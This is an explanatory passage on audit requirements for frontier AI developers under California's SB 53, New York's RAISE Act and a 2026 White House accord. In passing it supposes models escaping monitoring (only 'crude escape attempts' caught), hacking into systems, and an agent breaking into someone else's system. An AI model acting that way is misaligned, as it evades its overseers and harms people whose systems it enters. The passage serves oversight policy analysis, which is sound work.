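As enacted in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a yearly independent audit, and a developer could truthfully disclose that no outsider took part.

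New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with amendments to follow, takes a similar approach and also doesn't require a yearly outside audit. It applies from January 2027. Anyone planning an audit around either law should check the current text, since both states can still amend their laws or add rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

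The two state laws also cover less than the EU's code. In the comparison by Brundage and colleagues, all three fully cover information security. The code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, but the state laws cover them only partly and leave out harms such as emotional dependence. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the weaknesses of both state laws, as well as AVERI's case for auditing organisations instead of single models.

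The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency laws, is more optimistic in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. It expects independent auditors to verify developers' safety procedures and legal compliance, much as accountants check financial statements. Published frameworks would give auditors specific claims to test directly, such as a developer's statement that only 12 people can read its unreleased weights.

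An audit might also matter in court, where Brundage and colleagues suggest that a credible one could help a company show that it took reasonable care. This would depend on what the auditor examined. A SOC 2 report on customer data might help after a leak of that data, but it would be little use to a company whose agent had broken into someone else's system. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, so a provider can't assume that a certificate will protect it.

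### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a national audit commitment in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers:

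1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

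Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers at length, and none of them names a control framework such as the AICM, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 or RAND's levels. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so a common framework may follow, but until then each company can choose its own.

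Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A Type 2 SOC 2 report covers a similar question and has the same limit. If a company intends its monitoring to catch only crude escape attempts, and the monitoring catches them, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended. The auditor should therefore also assess whether what the company intended is adequate, although the accord doesn't require it.

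An AICM audit could supply some of the evidence, particularly on access, logging and the separation of test environments. It couldn't show whether a company monitors its models' alignment competently, or whether the company would notice that a model had become useful for making a chemical weapon. A company that gave the whole task to its existing SOC 2 auditor would also need people who can test models.

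The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, with SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

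Other federal expectations are harder to audit against because outsiders can't read them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting with AI companies in August led to a separate voluntary framework for frontier models, which the government has kept private.

The timetable sets no date for the outside auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with them. It also brings in the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. They can use that month to point out standards that are too vague to test, but they shouldn't write the standards themselves.
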